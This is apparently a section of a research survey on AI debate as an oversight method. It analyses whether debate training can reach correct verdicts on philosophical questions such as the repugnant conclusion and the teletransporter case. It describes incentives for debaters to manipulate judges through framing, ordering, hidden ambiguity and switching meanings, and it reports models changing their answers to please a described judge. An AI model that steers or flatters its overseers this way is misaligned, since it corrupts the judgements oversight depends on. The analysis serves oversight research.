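In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with the protocol on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, and were then trained separately. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote whether the final claims were true.

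Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning on its rewards in the debates. They also measured how far the prover had moved from the original model, and compared the estimator with an untrained one.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them about a 50% chance of being true.

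Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, but their evidence doesn't establish that. The prover was updated only every fifth iteration, for at most 100 iterations, so the smallest model received about 20 updates. With so little training, the results can't show what a well-trained prover would do. The theorem also assumes that Alice can break a claim into relevant parts, which these models could not do. The debates were short, and nobody measured whether the prover was hiding flaws. The experiment is evidence that a proof about ideal play doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, but we can learn very little from it about whether the protocol would work with models that can write a coherent argument.

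The experiment also relied on ground truth more than the protocol does. The estimator learned from true-or-false labels on the subclaims, and nobody could supply such labels for the moral claims in a debate about the dying patient.

### Rejecting an argument by its conclusion

Philosophers have long made Bob's complaint that something in the argument must be wrong. Zeno argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because whenever he reaches the place where it was, it has moved on. Anyone who had watched a race knew that the conclusion was false, but people disagreed for more than two thousand years about which step was wrong. The standard answer now comes from the mathematics of infinite series. If Achilles runs at 10 metres a second, the tortoise moves at 1, and the head start is 100 metres, the stretches take 10 seconds, 1 second, 0.1 seconds and so on. These infinitely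 many times add up to about 11.1 seconds.

G. E. Moore replied to the sceptic in a similar way. The sceptic argued from general principles about knowledge that Moore could not know there was a pencil in front of him. Moore answered that he was more certain of the pencil than of the principles, so at least one of the principles had to be false.

This is legitimate reasoning. If an argument is valid and all its premises are true, its conclusion must be true, so someone who is 99% sure that the conclusion is false must have doubts about the premises that add up to at least 99%. With 100 premises, that can be about 1% for each. With three, the average must be at least 33%. In a short argument, a judge can therefore reasonably ask Bob which premises he doubts and how much, as in prover-estimator debate. But a judge who refused to listen to Bob until he named the false premise would have had to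 rule for Zeno.

Either side can claim that its own starting point is the more certain one. The sceptic can tell Moore that the sceptical principles are more certain than the pencil's existence. A judge should reward a debater for rejecting an argument because of its conclusion only if the judge has better evidence about the conclusion than about the premises. In Zeno's case, that evidence comes from watching people run. On a contested question, the conclusion is what the debaters disagree about. If Bob says that a doctor plainly may not lie to a dying patient, and that Alice's argument must therefore contain a mistake, he will win before judges who already agreed with him. The reward would then train the model to repeat the judges' existing opinions.

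Bob can do better by constructing a parallel argument. In the eleventh century Anselm argued that God, as the greatest conceivable being, must exist, since a being that existed only in the mind would be less great. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. Readers could then examine whether the two arguments have the same form, even though Gaunilo did not say which step was wrong.

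Even a parallel argument is only as reliable as the judge's opinion of its conclusion. In 1792 Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* with *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, in which he pretended to extend the case for rights to animals. He expected his readers to find that absurd, and a judge who agreed with them would have rewarded him. But many people now think animals do have some rights, and nearly everyone thinks Wollstonecraft was right about women.

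### Are philosophical arguments stable?

Some philosophical arguments fail the stability condition badly. The sorites paradox begins with a heap of 10,000 grains of sand and the premise that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying the premise 9,999 times implies that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. Timothy Williamson holds that there is a sharp boundary that nobody can know. If he is right, exactly one of the 9,999 steps is false, and the paradox is an obfuscated argument. Others hold that every step is very slightly less than true. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can give each step a tiny chance of being false without choosing between these theories, and Alice gains almost nothing. But a sound argument with as many steps would do just as badly. For mathematics, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having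 a computer check the long proofs. A computer could also check the logic of a philosophical argument once someone had formalized it, but it could not tell whether the premises were true.

Stability also depends on how the subclaims combine, and people can disagree about that too. Suppose Alice lists nine considerations about the dying patient and says that six favor lying. If the majority decides, two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion, so ρ is 3. A philosopher who believes in strict rights may instead treat each of the nine as a possible objection, any one of which would forbid the lie if it succeeded. Alice then has to show that all nine fail, and ρ is 9. Over three levels of argument, these values compound to 27 and 729. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on the rule for combining subclaims before the debate starts, but much of Alice and Bob's disagreement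 is about that rule.

Adding more arguments for the same conclusion may not help either. Ten thought experiments about lying to patients may all draw on one feeling about honesty, just as ten studies may all draw on the same data. Pfau raised a related worry about mathematical taste. He suggested testing debate on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge, but he was unsure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

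Many philosophical arguments are short, however. Moore's sceptic needs only two or three premises, and an argument that needs all three of its premises has a ρ of 3. The judge can examine every premise, so the argument's length would not cause the judge to miss a flaw. But two people may agree that the three premises cannot all be true and still reject different ones.

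## When an argument ends in a contested intuition

Derek Parfit published an argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that has divided moral philosophers ever since. It belongs to population ethics, which compares possible worlds with different numbers of people in them. Each of its few premises looks plausible on its own, but together they imply what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Few specialists expect to find a hidden mistake in the logic, so anyone who rejects the conclusion, including a judge in a debate, has to decide which premise to give up.

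### Three worlds

Each life in this example has a score for how well it goes. A wonderful life scores 100, a life barely worth living scores 1, and a life that scores below 0 is worse than no life at all. The worlds below follow the philosopher Michael Huemer's simplified version of Parfit's argument, but with larger populations.

| World | Inhabitants | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
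| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 101, and 990 billion more at 1 | 2,000 billion | 2 |
| Z | 1,000 billion people at 3 | 3,000 billion | 3 |

Alice says that Z is better than A, and she offers three premises.

- Addition: A+ is better than A, because everyone in A gains a little and the new people have lives worth living.
- Equality: Z is better than A+, because welfare is higher in total and on average, and everyone has the same amount.
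- Transitivity: if Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

Bob cannot fault the logic, so he has to reject a premise. Philosophers have challenged all three. Those who rank worlds by average welfare reject addition, since the average falls from 100 to 2. Critical-level theorists can reject it too, because they count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. With a threshold of 5, each of the 990 billion new people subtracts 4 from the value of A+. Parfit later cast doubt on equality, suggesting that a change might be for the worse if it destroyed the best things in life, even if it brought larger benefits overall. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels questioned transitivity. Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö accept the repugnant conclusion, and in 2021 more than two dozen philosophers and economists signed a statement saying that a theory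 isn't disqualified just because it implies that conclusion.

Each premise is a leaf of the debate, a point where the debaters may have nothing more basic to offer and the judge has to answer directly. To answer, she relies on an intuition, a judgement that seems right when she considers the case and that she does not derive from anything else.

### What the verdicts reward

Suppose 70% of judges accept equality, 55% accept transitivity and 40% accept addition. If the debate follows a single line of argument to its end, the judge votes on one premise, and Alice's average reward depends on which one.

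| Where the debate ends | Alice's average reward | Difference from the baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Transitivity | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Addition | 0.40 | −0.10 |

If Bob chooses the leaf, as he does in the prime-counting game, he will attack addition every time, and the model will learn to answer that Z is not better. Alice wants the debate to end at equality, so she could dismiss addition as too obvious to discuss and say something provocative about equality that Bob is likely to attack. If this works, the model will learn to answer that Z is better, even though the judges' opinions are the same in both cases. Bob's choice did no harm in the prime-counting game because a correct count left him nothing false to attack. Here he can expect to win 60% of debates by attacking addition, whether or not it is true.

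A vote on one leaf also ignores how the judges' opinions fit together. If their opinions on the three premises are independent, only 0.7 × 0.55 × 0.4, or about 15%, of them accept all three, yet Alice can win 70% of debates. Three judges are enough to produce a stranger result:

| | Addition | Equality | Transitivity | Is Z better than A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
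| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, and all three reject Alice's answer. But she wins by two votes to one wherever the debate ends, even if Bob chooses the leaf. Her reward is 0.67, and the model learns to give an answer that none of its judges believes. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this pattern the discursive dilemma. The mathematical guarantees don't rule it out, because they ensure only that debate matches the result of putting every leaf to the judges, and taking the majority view at each leaf would also lead to Z. A developer could avoid the problem by asking each judge about all three premises and the conclusion. That is easy with three premises, but debate is meant for arguments too large for anyone to judge in full.

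The debaters can also choose their words. Alice can describe the people added in A+ as having lives worth living, and Bob can describe them as barely glad to be alive. Both descriptions are accurate, so neither debater can expose the other's as a lie. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty when he considers whether a very capable AI could avoid manipulating people by asking them what counts as manipulation. The AI might be able to predict how people's answers would change with the wording of the question.

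In *automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues accept that some of the small questions in a debate will still require judgement and that experts will disagree on the answers. They argue that breaking up a large question is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. That is plausible for equality, where the judge only has to compare two distributions of welfare among the same people. It is much less clear for addition, where she has to decide what a new life is worth, which is most of what made the original question hard.

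### How easily intuitions move

Debaters can steer a judge further when her intuitions are less stable. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same result on average. Among participants told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. Among those told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, 22% chose it.

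Professional philosophers' moral judgements can depend on the order in which they read cases. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers, other academics and people outside universities the same moral dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can save them either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing someone into its path. People who read the pushing case first judged the diversion more harshly. The order affected philosophers about as much as the other groups, and it also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a second study, in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording, and philosophers who reported expertise on the issue were just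 as susceptible.

Random ordering would largely cancel out these effects over many debates, but debaters choose what to mention first. Suppose 55% of judges accept addition when they read about it before the conclusion, and 45% when they read about it after. By learning to put it first, Alice moves her reward from 0.05 below the baseline to 0.05 above it. This small difference changes which answer training reinforces.

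Lucius Caviola and colleagues studied intuitions about population ethics in 2022 and found that participants cared about both total and average welfare. Participants even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered slightly less and so raised the average. Their preference for a higher total became stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect. Judges who vote quickly may therefore rate Z more harshly than they would after more thought.

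Intuitions might also differ between groups of judges. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students of Western and East Asian background disagreed about whether a person whose justified belief is true only by luck knows it. Their samples were small, and later researchers failed to reproduce the difference. Edouard Machery and colleagues put similar cases to people in 23 countries and found that the usual view among philosophers, that such a person lacks knowledge, was widespread.

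Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) collected answers to three trolley cases from 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country people ranked the cases in the same order, but the share who approved of each sacrifice varied widely. Debate training uses that share as its reward, so judges from two countries could agree on which sacrifice is worse and still produce rewards on opposite sides of 0.5.

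More agreement among judges would make the reward more consistent and give debaters less room to steer the verdict, but it wouldn't show that the shared intuition is right. For much of history, people in many societies agreed that slavery was acceptable, and judges drawn from those societies would have consistently rewarded debaters for defending it.

### Wei Dai and Irving on unfamiliar questions

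Premises about 990 billion people are very different from anything a judge has had to decide before. Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), which the original debate paper partly inspired, describes philosophy as the method people use for questions they have no established way of answering. Metaphilosophy is the study of that method. Dai stresses that philosophy is slow. A proof can end a dispute in mathematics, but perhaps no fixed number of rounds of debate would settle every philosophical problem. He compares philosophy to a computer that can keep revising its answer. Even if it eventually arrives at the right one, nobody watching can tell whether the current answer is final, yet a training debate has to stop and produce a reward.

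Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities. People propose arguments, evaluate them, and change how they do both in response to the arguments they have heard. He thinks machine learning might be able to imitate evaluation, and a developer could then search for the arguments the imitation rates highest. Debate training with a model judge comes close to this, but it leaves out the third activity. If developers trained the judge on the verdicts of people who had never heard of the repugnant conclusion, it might go on accepting the addition premise in debate after debate, while those same people would have started to doubt the premise once they saw that it led to the repugnant conclusion.

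In 2025 Dai discussed this with Irving in the comments on the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which leaves out questions involving value judgements. Dai worried that debaters would drive judges, or the models imitating them, towards questions unlike any they had met. Buhl and colleagues propose keeping the questions in use similar to those in training, and continuing to train. Dai replied that the problem could arise during training, if a judge faced a new kind of question and answered in confusion or needed a long time to think. He added that human philosophy is path dependent, because people accept wrong ideas and are then hard to dissuade. He cited as evidence the split between analytic and continental philosophy, and confident disagreements among analytic philosophers. He hoped that people make philosophical progress when left to themselves, but doubted that the process could withstand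 much outside pressure.

The split between traditions is weak evidence for path dependence, since the two sides may be interested in different questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments support Dai better, because the order of the cases changed which principles philosophers endorsed. The philosophers answered in one sitting, so the experiments don't show that a person misled by a debate stays misled. But Dai's point about pressure doesn't require a lasting effect, because training selects for whatever sways judges, and the effect only has to last until the judge votes.

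Irving agreed with much of this but was more hopeful about working with imperfect theories. He compared them to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at very high speeds but still useful across a wide range. Suppose people have theory A, and the AI has worked out a better theory B that people cannot follow. People still know roughly the range in which they have tested A. A debater could argue that A does not settle a question because the question lies outside that range, and the judge could accept this without understanding B. People would not benefit from B, but they would avoid being misled by A. Irving conceded that this helps only if lacking B does not harm people, as it might if several AI systems were competing.

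Physicists discovered the limits of Newton's theory by measurement. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than the theory allowed, more than fifty years before Einstein explained why. In population ethics, the nearest thing to a failed measurement is a conflict between a theory and a strong intuition. Someone who finds the repugnant conclusion unacceptable will say the conflict shows the limits of counting total welfare, whereas Huemer will say the intuition is unreliable, because nobody can properly imagine such large numbers. They can agree that the populations involved are unfamiliar and still disagree about which belief has stopped being reliable.

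Letting debaters call a question out of range would also change how they play. Suppose the call ends the debate and gives each side a reward of 0.5. Alice expects 0.4 on addition, so she will always make the call, and Bob will do the same on equality, where he expects 0.3. The model would learn to call a question out of range whenever it was losing. Requiring the judge to agree would help, but whether addition is out of range would itself be a contested leaf. If judges did apply the rule well, debates about Z would not favor any answer. That is probably the right outcome, but the model would learn nothing from them about which answer is correct.

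Dai replied that decision theory, the study of rational choice, is far more confused than this comparison suggests. Martín Soto, a researcher whom Buhl and colleagues thank for comments, then objected to the focus on philosophy. He separated questions whose answers take a lot of resources to find from questions that have no ground truth, such as those in ethics and decision theory, where people deliberate about conflicting intuitions to discover what they want. He argued that the first kind will cause trouble sooner in technical subjects, and that a solution should work for any subject. He agreed that deliberating badly about the second kind could waste most of the value of the future, but thought this was unrelated to the technical problem of getting debate to work.

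This fits the safety case, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to train on moral questions. Soto's classification is also contested. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. Even if ethics has no ground truth, judges can still make mistakes about it. For example, a judge who accepts addition because Alice told her that the average welfare in A+ is 50 has made an error that Bob can correct with arithmetic.

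### Three standards for a correct verdict

If moral realism is right, either A+ is better than A or it isn't, and a large majority of judges could be mistaken. Truth is the most natural standard for a verdict, but a developer cannot check the votes against it.

Reflective equilibrium is a less demanding standard. As Carlsmith describes it, a philosopher moves back and forth between intuitions about particular cases and general principles, revising both until they fit. Intuitions carry weight, but the philosopher may discard some of them and favors simpler principles. Under this standard, debaters can look for inconsistencies in a judge's beliefs. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of each of Alice's three premises and 90% sure that Z is not better than A. Her doubts about the premises are 20% each and add up to 60%, so she can consistently be at most 60% sure that the conclusion is false. Alice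 or Bob can show her this inconsistency without an answer key.

She can then repair her beliefs in several ways. She might lower her confidence that Z is not better from 90% to 60%, or keep it at 90% and lower her confidence in each premise from 80% to 70%. Either repair would make her beliefs consistent, and Alice will recommend one while Bob recommends the other. Debate can usefully reward a debater for finding the inconsistency, but it also rewards the debater whose repair the judge happens to prefer. Carlsmith notes that philosophers themselves disagree about how to harmonize their beliefs.

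His own standard is what people would endorse on reflection. He calls this kind of reasoning "human-like philosophy" rather than "correct philosophy" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend human concepts to new cases. One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Different value systems give different answers, and so may different ways of refining the same value system. People may still care that an AI refines their values the way they would, much as they care about the values themselves, even if they cannot describe that way exactly.

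Carlsmith separates the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to acquire the capability, and regards the disposition as the main challenge. Debate training could easily instill the wrong disposition. A model might be able to predict that most judges would accept addition after a month of thought, and still attack it because 60% of them reject it today. To reward the reflective answer, a developer would have to collect some verdicts from people who had thought about the question for a month. Caviola's results suggest that reflection can change opinions about population ethics, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's suggest that a short delay does not remove the influence of order and wording. The slow verdicts would therefore be better evidence of what people endorse on reflection, but they might still be influenced by how the debaters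 presented the case.

Carlsmith also accepts that different people might reflect differently and reach different conclusions, so the developer has to decide whose reflection counts. Evaluating the result is harder than in forecasting, where a developer can at least grade old predictions. A developer can observe how moral opinion changes and where people come to agree, but Carlsmith points out that this does not show that they are right.

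Wei Dai wants a more ambitious solution, which is to understand metaphilosophy well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. He lists this among the most promising technical approaches in the comments on his *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that people could first build an AI that accepts human correction and then work on metaphilosophy with its help. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI might not help much if people had made little progress on it by then. For instance, if they used debate to find out what makes a philosophical argument good, the judges would have to assess arguments about that too. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he suggests that a solution may take several decades at least. Elsewhere he writes that the account of how to reflect would have to be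 so convincing that everyone ended up agreeing with it.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It points out that philosophy is mostly a priori, or done by thought alone, so an AI would not have to wait for experiments. That should help an AI produce philosophical arguments quickly, but it doesn't make them easier to check, since philosophy has neither experiments nor agreed proofs to settle disputes.

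### Adding up related intuitions

Philosophers rarely rest an argument on a single intuition. Alice might instead argue against addition by describing ten imaginary worlds in which adding people with poor lives seems to make things worse. If the worlds are closely related, each may add little evidence to the others, as with studies that share data.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why debate handles this badly with an example from AI safety. An AI produces ten research papers, each with evidence that its successor is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the papers all assume the same theory of how models behave, and the theory is wrong, they can all be wrong together. Each paper might be sound on its own terms while confidence in the overall conclusion is still far too high. Debate typically breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so that the claim follows if every step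 is true. With evidence of this kind, each part contributes a probability, and combining the probabilities correctly requires knowing how the errors are related. Those relations can be complicated, because the errors in a group of papers may be dependent even when the errors in any two of them are independent.

The same calculation applies to Alice's ten worlds. Suppose the judge initially gives a 50% chance to her claim that adding such people makes a world worse. Each case has an 80% chance of producing the intuition Alice wants if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If all ten cases produce it and the cases are independent, the odds double ten times to 1,024 to 1, and the judge should be 99.9% sure of the claim.

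Now suppose there is some chance that all ten intuitions come from a common distortion that would produce them whether or not the claim is true. Readers may, for example, picture a life barely worth living as a miserable one. If the chance of such a distortion is s, the odds in favor of the claim become

(s + (1 − s) × 0.8<sup>10</sup>) ÷ (s + (1 − s) × 0.4<sup>10</sup>).

With s at 5%, the judge should be only 75% sure. With s at 30%, she should be 56% sure, and ten unanimous cases are then weaker evidence than one, because the distortion is a likely explanation for the unanimity. Alice and Bob will mostly disagree about s, which the judge cannot estimate from any single case. If the debate ends at one case, she may agree that it supports Alice and never consider what the ten have in common. In prover-estimator debate, Bob at least has to say how the subclaims depend on one another, but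 Bowkis and colleagues think no existing protocol handles the problem satisfactorily.

Debate also gives Alice a reason to make the problem worse, because she chooses the cases and training rewards her for choosing ones that judges find convincing. If one distortion reliably wins votes, her ten cases will tend to share it. The judges may share it too. Bowkis and colleagues list biases shared by human reviewers as a source of related errors, along with the weights and training data shared by the AI systems that produce the work. When Alice, Bob and the model judge all come from the same base model, Bob may fail to notice the distortion for the same reason that Alice found it persuasive.

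Bob can test for some distortions by changing the cases. If he suspects that large numbers confuse people, he can replace 990 billion new people with 990 and ask whether the addition still seems bad. If he suspects that readers imagine misery, he can describe an ordinary day in a life that scores 1. A developer could put both versions to fresh judges and count the answers, which would make part of the dispute empirical. If the intuition disappears when the numbers are small, Bob will say that large numbers mislead people, and Alice will say that adding a few poor lives is harmless but adding 990 billion is not.

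## Questions that do not have two sides

Alice and Bob argued about worlds Z and A as if one of them had to be right, but many philosophical questions don't have two opposed answers, one right and one wrong. A word in the question may have two meanings, the question may assume something false, or several answers may be defensible. An assigned-side debate still needs two opposed answers, and the judge has to reward one of them.

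### The teletransporter

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit also describes a machine that scans your body, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars out of new matter. The copy remembers your life and believes it is you. Parfit asks whether you have survived the journey or have died and left a replica behind.

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, put this question to professional philosophers in 2020. According to its *Survey Results*, 40.1% of the 1,575 who answered accepted or leaned towards death, 35.2% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 25.5% gave another answer.

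Those other answers include accepting both options, rejecting both, taking an intermediate view and calling the question too unclear to answer. They also include "agnostic", which PhilPapers groups with "no fact of the matter" as a neutral answer. An agnostic may well think the question has exactly two sides and not know which is right, so fewer than 25.5% rejected the choice itself.

The wording of a question seems to matter a great deal. When PhilPapers asked whether first-trimester abortion is permissible, only 5.8% gave an answer other than the two offered. The figure was 7.2% for capital punishment and 24.9% for the trolley problem. One likely reason is that "permissible" and "impermissible" cover nearly every view, whereas the trolley question asks what one *ought* to do and leaves no room for someone who thinks either choice is allowed. Among moral theories, 37% favored virtue ethics,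 which starts from good character, but only 25% favored it alone. The rest also accepted a theory based on duties or on consequences. A debate between virtue and duty would have made people who accept both choose between them.

### What hiding an ambiguity earns

Suppose that the best answer to the teletransporter question is "it depends on what you mean by surviving". You survive if it means that someone with your memories and character carries on, but not if it means that your living body does. Many philosophers who chose a side would disagree, because they think that only one of these is the right account of what a person is. Parfit came closer to this answer. He thought that once we know what happens to the body and the mind, it can be an empty question whether the person on Mars is you.

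Suppose also that 70% of judges vote yes if nobody mentions the two meanings, but split evenly once a debater explains them. If "it depends" is available as an answer, 80% of judges prefer it to a plain yes or no. Alice then gets the following rewards, and Bob gets the remainder.

| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Nobody explains the ambiguity | Someone explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.7 | 0.5 |
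| No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| It depends | Yes or no | – | 0.8 |
| Yes or no | It depends | – | 0.2 |
| It depends | It depends | – | 0.5 |

With assigned sides, only the top two rows are possible. When Alice defends yes, she earns 0.7 by keeping quiet about the ambiguity, but Bob can raise his reward from 0.3 to 0.5 by exposing it. A consultant arguing for yes without an opponent would hide it. If explaining the ambiguity instead convinced judges that only the mind matters, so that 85% voted yes, Alice would want to explain it and Bob would want to avoid it. Since one debater's loss is the other's gain, one of them has a reason to expose any ambiguity that would change the vote.

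This incentive has limits. Neither debater gains from explaining the ambiguity if it doesn't change the vote. Under a tight word limit, Bob will explain it only if that wins more votes than the argument he has to leave out. When he does expose the ambiguity, both debaters receive 0.5, the baseline, so training stops favoring yes. But it can't teach the model to answer "it depends", because nobody was allowed to give that answer.

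When a question rests on a false assumption, training can reward a debater for exposing the assumption and still teach the model a misleading answer. Bertrand Russell's example is the claim that the present King of France is bald. If a developer turns this claim into a yes-or-no question, Bob can win for "no" by pointing out that France has no king. The model then learns to answer "no", and a reader who sees only that answer may conclude that France has a king who isn't bald.

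### Letting debaters choose their answers

If the debaters can choose their answers freely, any row of the table can occur, and "it depends" is Alice's best choice whatever Bob says. It earns her 0.8 if Bob gives a plain answer. If Bob also says "it depends", it earns her 0.5, while a plain answer would earn her 0.2. Both debaters should therefore learn to say "it depends".

That result assumes that 80% of judges appreciate the distinction. If judges dislike hedging and only 35% prefer "it depends" to "yes", the model will learn to say "yes". Judges who like hedging too much will instead train it to answer "it depends" to every question, including those with a definite answer, such as whether 15 is prime.

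When a question has several defensible answers, the model can also be left with no stable answer to settle on. Suppose three judges rank three ethical theories from best to worst. The first judge's order is duty, consequences, virtue; the second's is consequences, virtue, duty; and the third's is virtue, duty, consequences. Duty then beats consequences, consequences beats virtue, and virtue beats duty, each by two votes to one, so whichever answer the model favors, another will defeat it. A developer who ran only one of these contests would see a clear winner and might mistake it for the best theory.

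A model that is free to choose its answer can choose the one the judge wants to hear. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, gave four models 145 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and asked which side each would rather defend. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's earlier answer, the model often switched to the judge's side. Models rarely switched when given no description of a judge. The experiment involved no training, and the judge that later decided the debates did not adopt the outlook described. The results show that models readily adapt their answers to a judge, but they do not show how much models would gain by doing so.

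### Judging which answer is better

A judge can also compare answers without declaring either one true. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a mathematical model of debate in which each answer has a distance from the truth. If the question is which restaurant to visit, the distance could be how dissatisfied the diner would be. For the teletransporter question, "it depends" could have a distance of 0, and yes and no could each have a distance of 0.5. But the model also allows the designer to restrict the answers to yes and no. Both would then be equally far from the truth, so something other than closeness to the truth would decide the winner.

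Barnes and colleagues built this kind of comparison into their rules. Their judge decides whether a claim together with an objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. If Alice says that you survive, Bob can object that only your memories and character do, without having to argue that you die. Alice's best defense is to include that qualification from the start, which is what a developer would want her to learn. But nearly any statement about ethics or personal identity can be made slightly more accurate, so Bob may also win with qualifications that hardly matter. The judge has to decide when extra precision stops being helpful.

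### Draws and undecided judges

A judge who finds two answers equally good could call a draw and give each debater 0.5. Bob, who expects 0.3 for defending no, would then have a reason to point out the ambiguity. But he would also try to confuse the judge about clear questions, just as a losing debater would call them out of range. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in preliminary training runs on mathematics, debate with draws did no better than training without an opponent.

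*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) presents a version of debate in which the judge has to choose between two answers but can decline to favor either with confidence if neither debater makes a compelling case. The debaters' reward is the judge's confidence, so an undecided judge produces much the same result as a draw. Unlike with a draw, though, the judge can be undecided for any reason, including that both debaters argued badly.

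Changing the reward for an undecided debate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer gives each debater only 0.2 when the judge is undecided, to discourage them from confusing the judge. Alice expects 0.7 from a verdict and Bob expects 0.3, so neither will mention an ambiguity that might leave the judge undecided. If the reward is 0.5, Bob will mention it, but training doesn't move the model towards any answer. Letting the judge decline can keep the model from learning the wrong thing, but the model will learn to say "it depends" only if that answer can win.

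### Fixing what the words mean

A debater can also exploit an ambiguity by switching between meanings. Suppose Alice argues that the person who steps out on Mars is you, and that if so, you have nothing to fear from the machine. When Bob attacks the first claim, she says she only meant that the person has your memories and character, which is plainly true. When he attacks the second, she says she meant that the person is the same person as you, which makes that claim plausible.

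Barnes and colleagues saw this tactic in a physics debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the remaining ice if the opponent questioned the extra displacement, and the ice and air together if the opponent questioned the overflow. Debaters had 250 characters for each argument, which often wasn't enough for the honest one to explain the switch.

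With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from before his attack what she means by "is you". If the copy says she means having your memories and character, Bob attacks the claim that you have nothing to fear. If it says she means being the very same person, he attacks the claim that this person is you. Alice therefore does best to choose one meaning and keep to it. This stops her from switching between meanings, but the judge still doesn't know which one the original question had, and Alice will choose the one that suits her side.

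A debater may also reply that the question is badly framed. Under the approach of Barnes and colleagues, her opponent can quote this reply to stop her from relying on the claim later. This is fair to a debater who agrees with Parfit that the question is empty, because she doesn't need the claim. But Barnes and colleagues also hope that a judge will treat a refusal to choose between the offered meanings as evasive. Such a refusal usually would be evasive in physics, but in philosophy it may be the most honest reply available, and a judge who punished it would teach the model to accept bad questions.

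### When both debaters give the same answer

The original game lets Alice and Bob give the same answer. If both say "it depends", the judge can still reward whichever explains it better. But if the reward depends only on comparing the answers, two identical answers always tie, and neither debater is rewarded for saying anything useful.

In August 2026 researchers demonstrated this with a new version of the 2018 digit experiment. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge, a small image classifier, only four. The debaters were search procedures that calculated which cells to reveal. In the main experiments, the judge learned from the true labels as it went along. The researchers compared three rules for Bob:

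- Under the critic rule, he names no answer and only tries to lower the judge's score for Alice's.
- Under the rival rule, he names an answer straight after Alice, and the reward depends on the difference between the judge's scores for the two.
- Under the commit-last rule, he names his answer only after all four cells are visible.

Under the rival rule, Bob often copied Alice's answer. The difference was then zero whatever the cells showed, so the debaters stopped choosing informative ones. When the judge could not see Alice's answer, it identified about 58% of handwritten digits correctly, slightly fewer than the 61% it identified from random cells. Under the commit-last rule, it identified 88% when each debater revealed two cells at once and 81% when they took turns revealing one. Under this rule, Bob no longer knows in advance that the debate will be a tie, so he has a reason to look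 for cells that favor a different answer, though he still has to name that answer and can't only criticize.

The researchers therefore suggest testing the commit-last rule in more realistic debates, though their own results support it only modestly. The judge did better under the critic rule, with 92% and 85%, and better still with a single consultant, at 96%. Even under the rival rule, Alice's own answer was right about 90% of the time. Once the judge could see her answer, all three rules gave nearly the same accuracy as consultancy.

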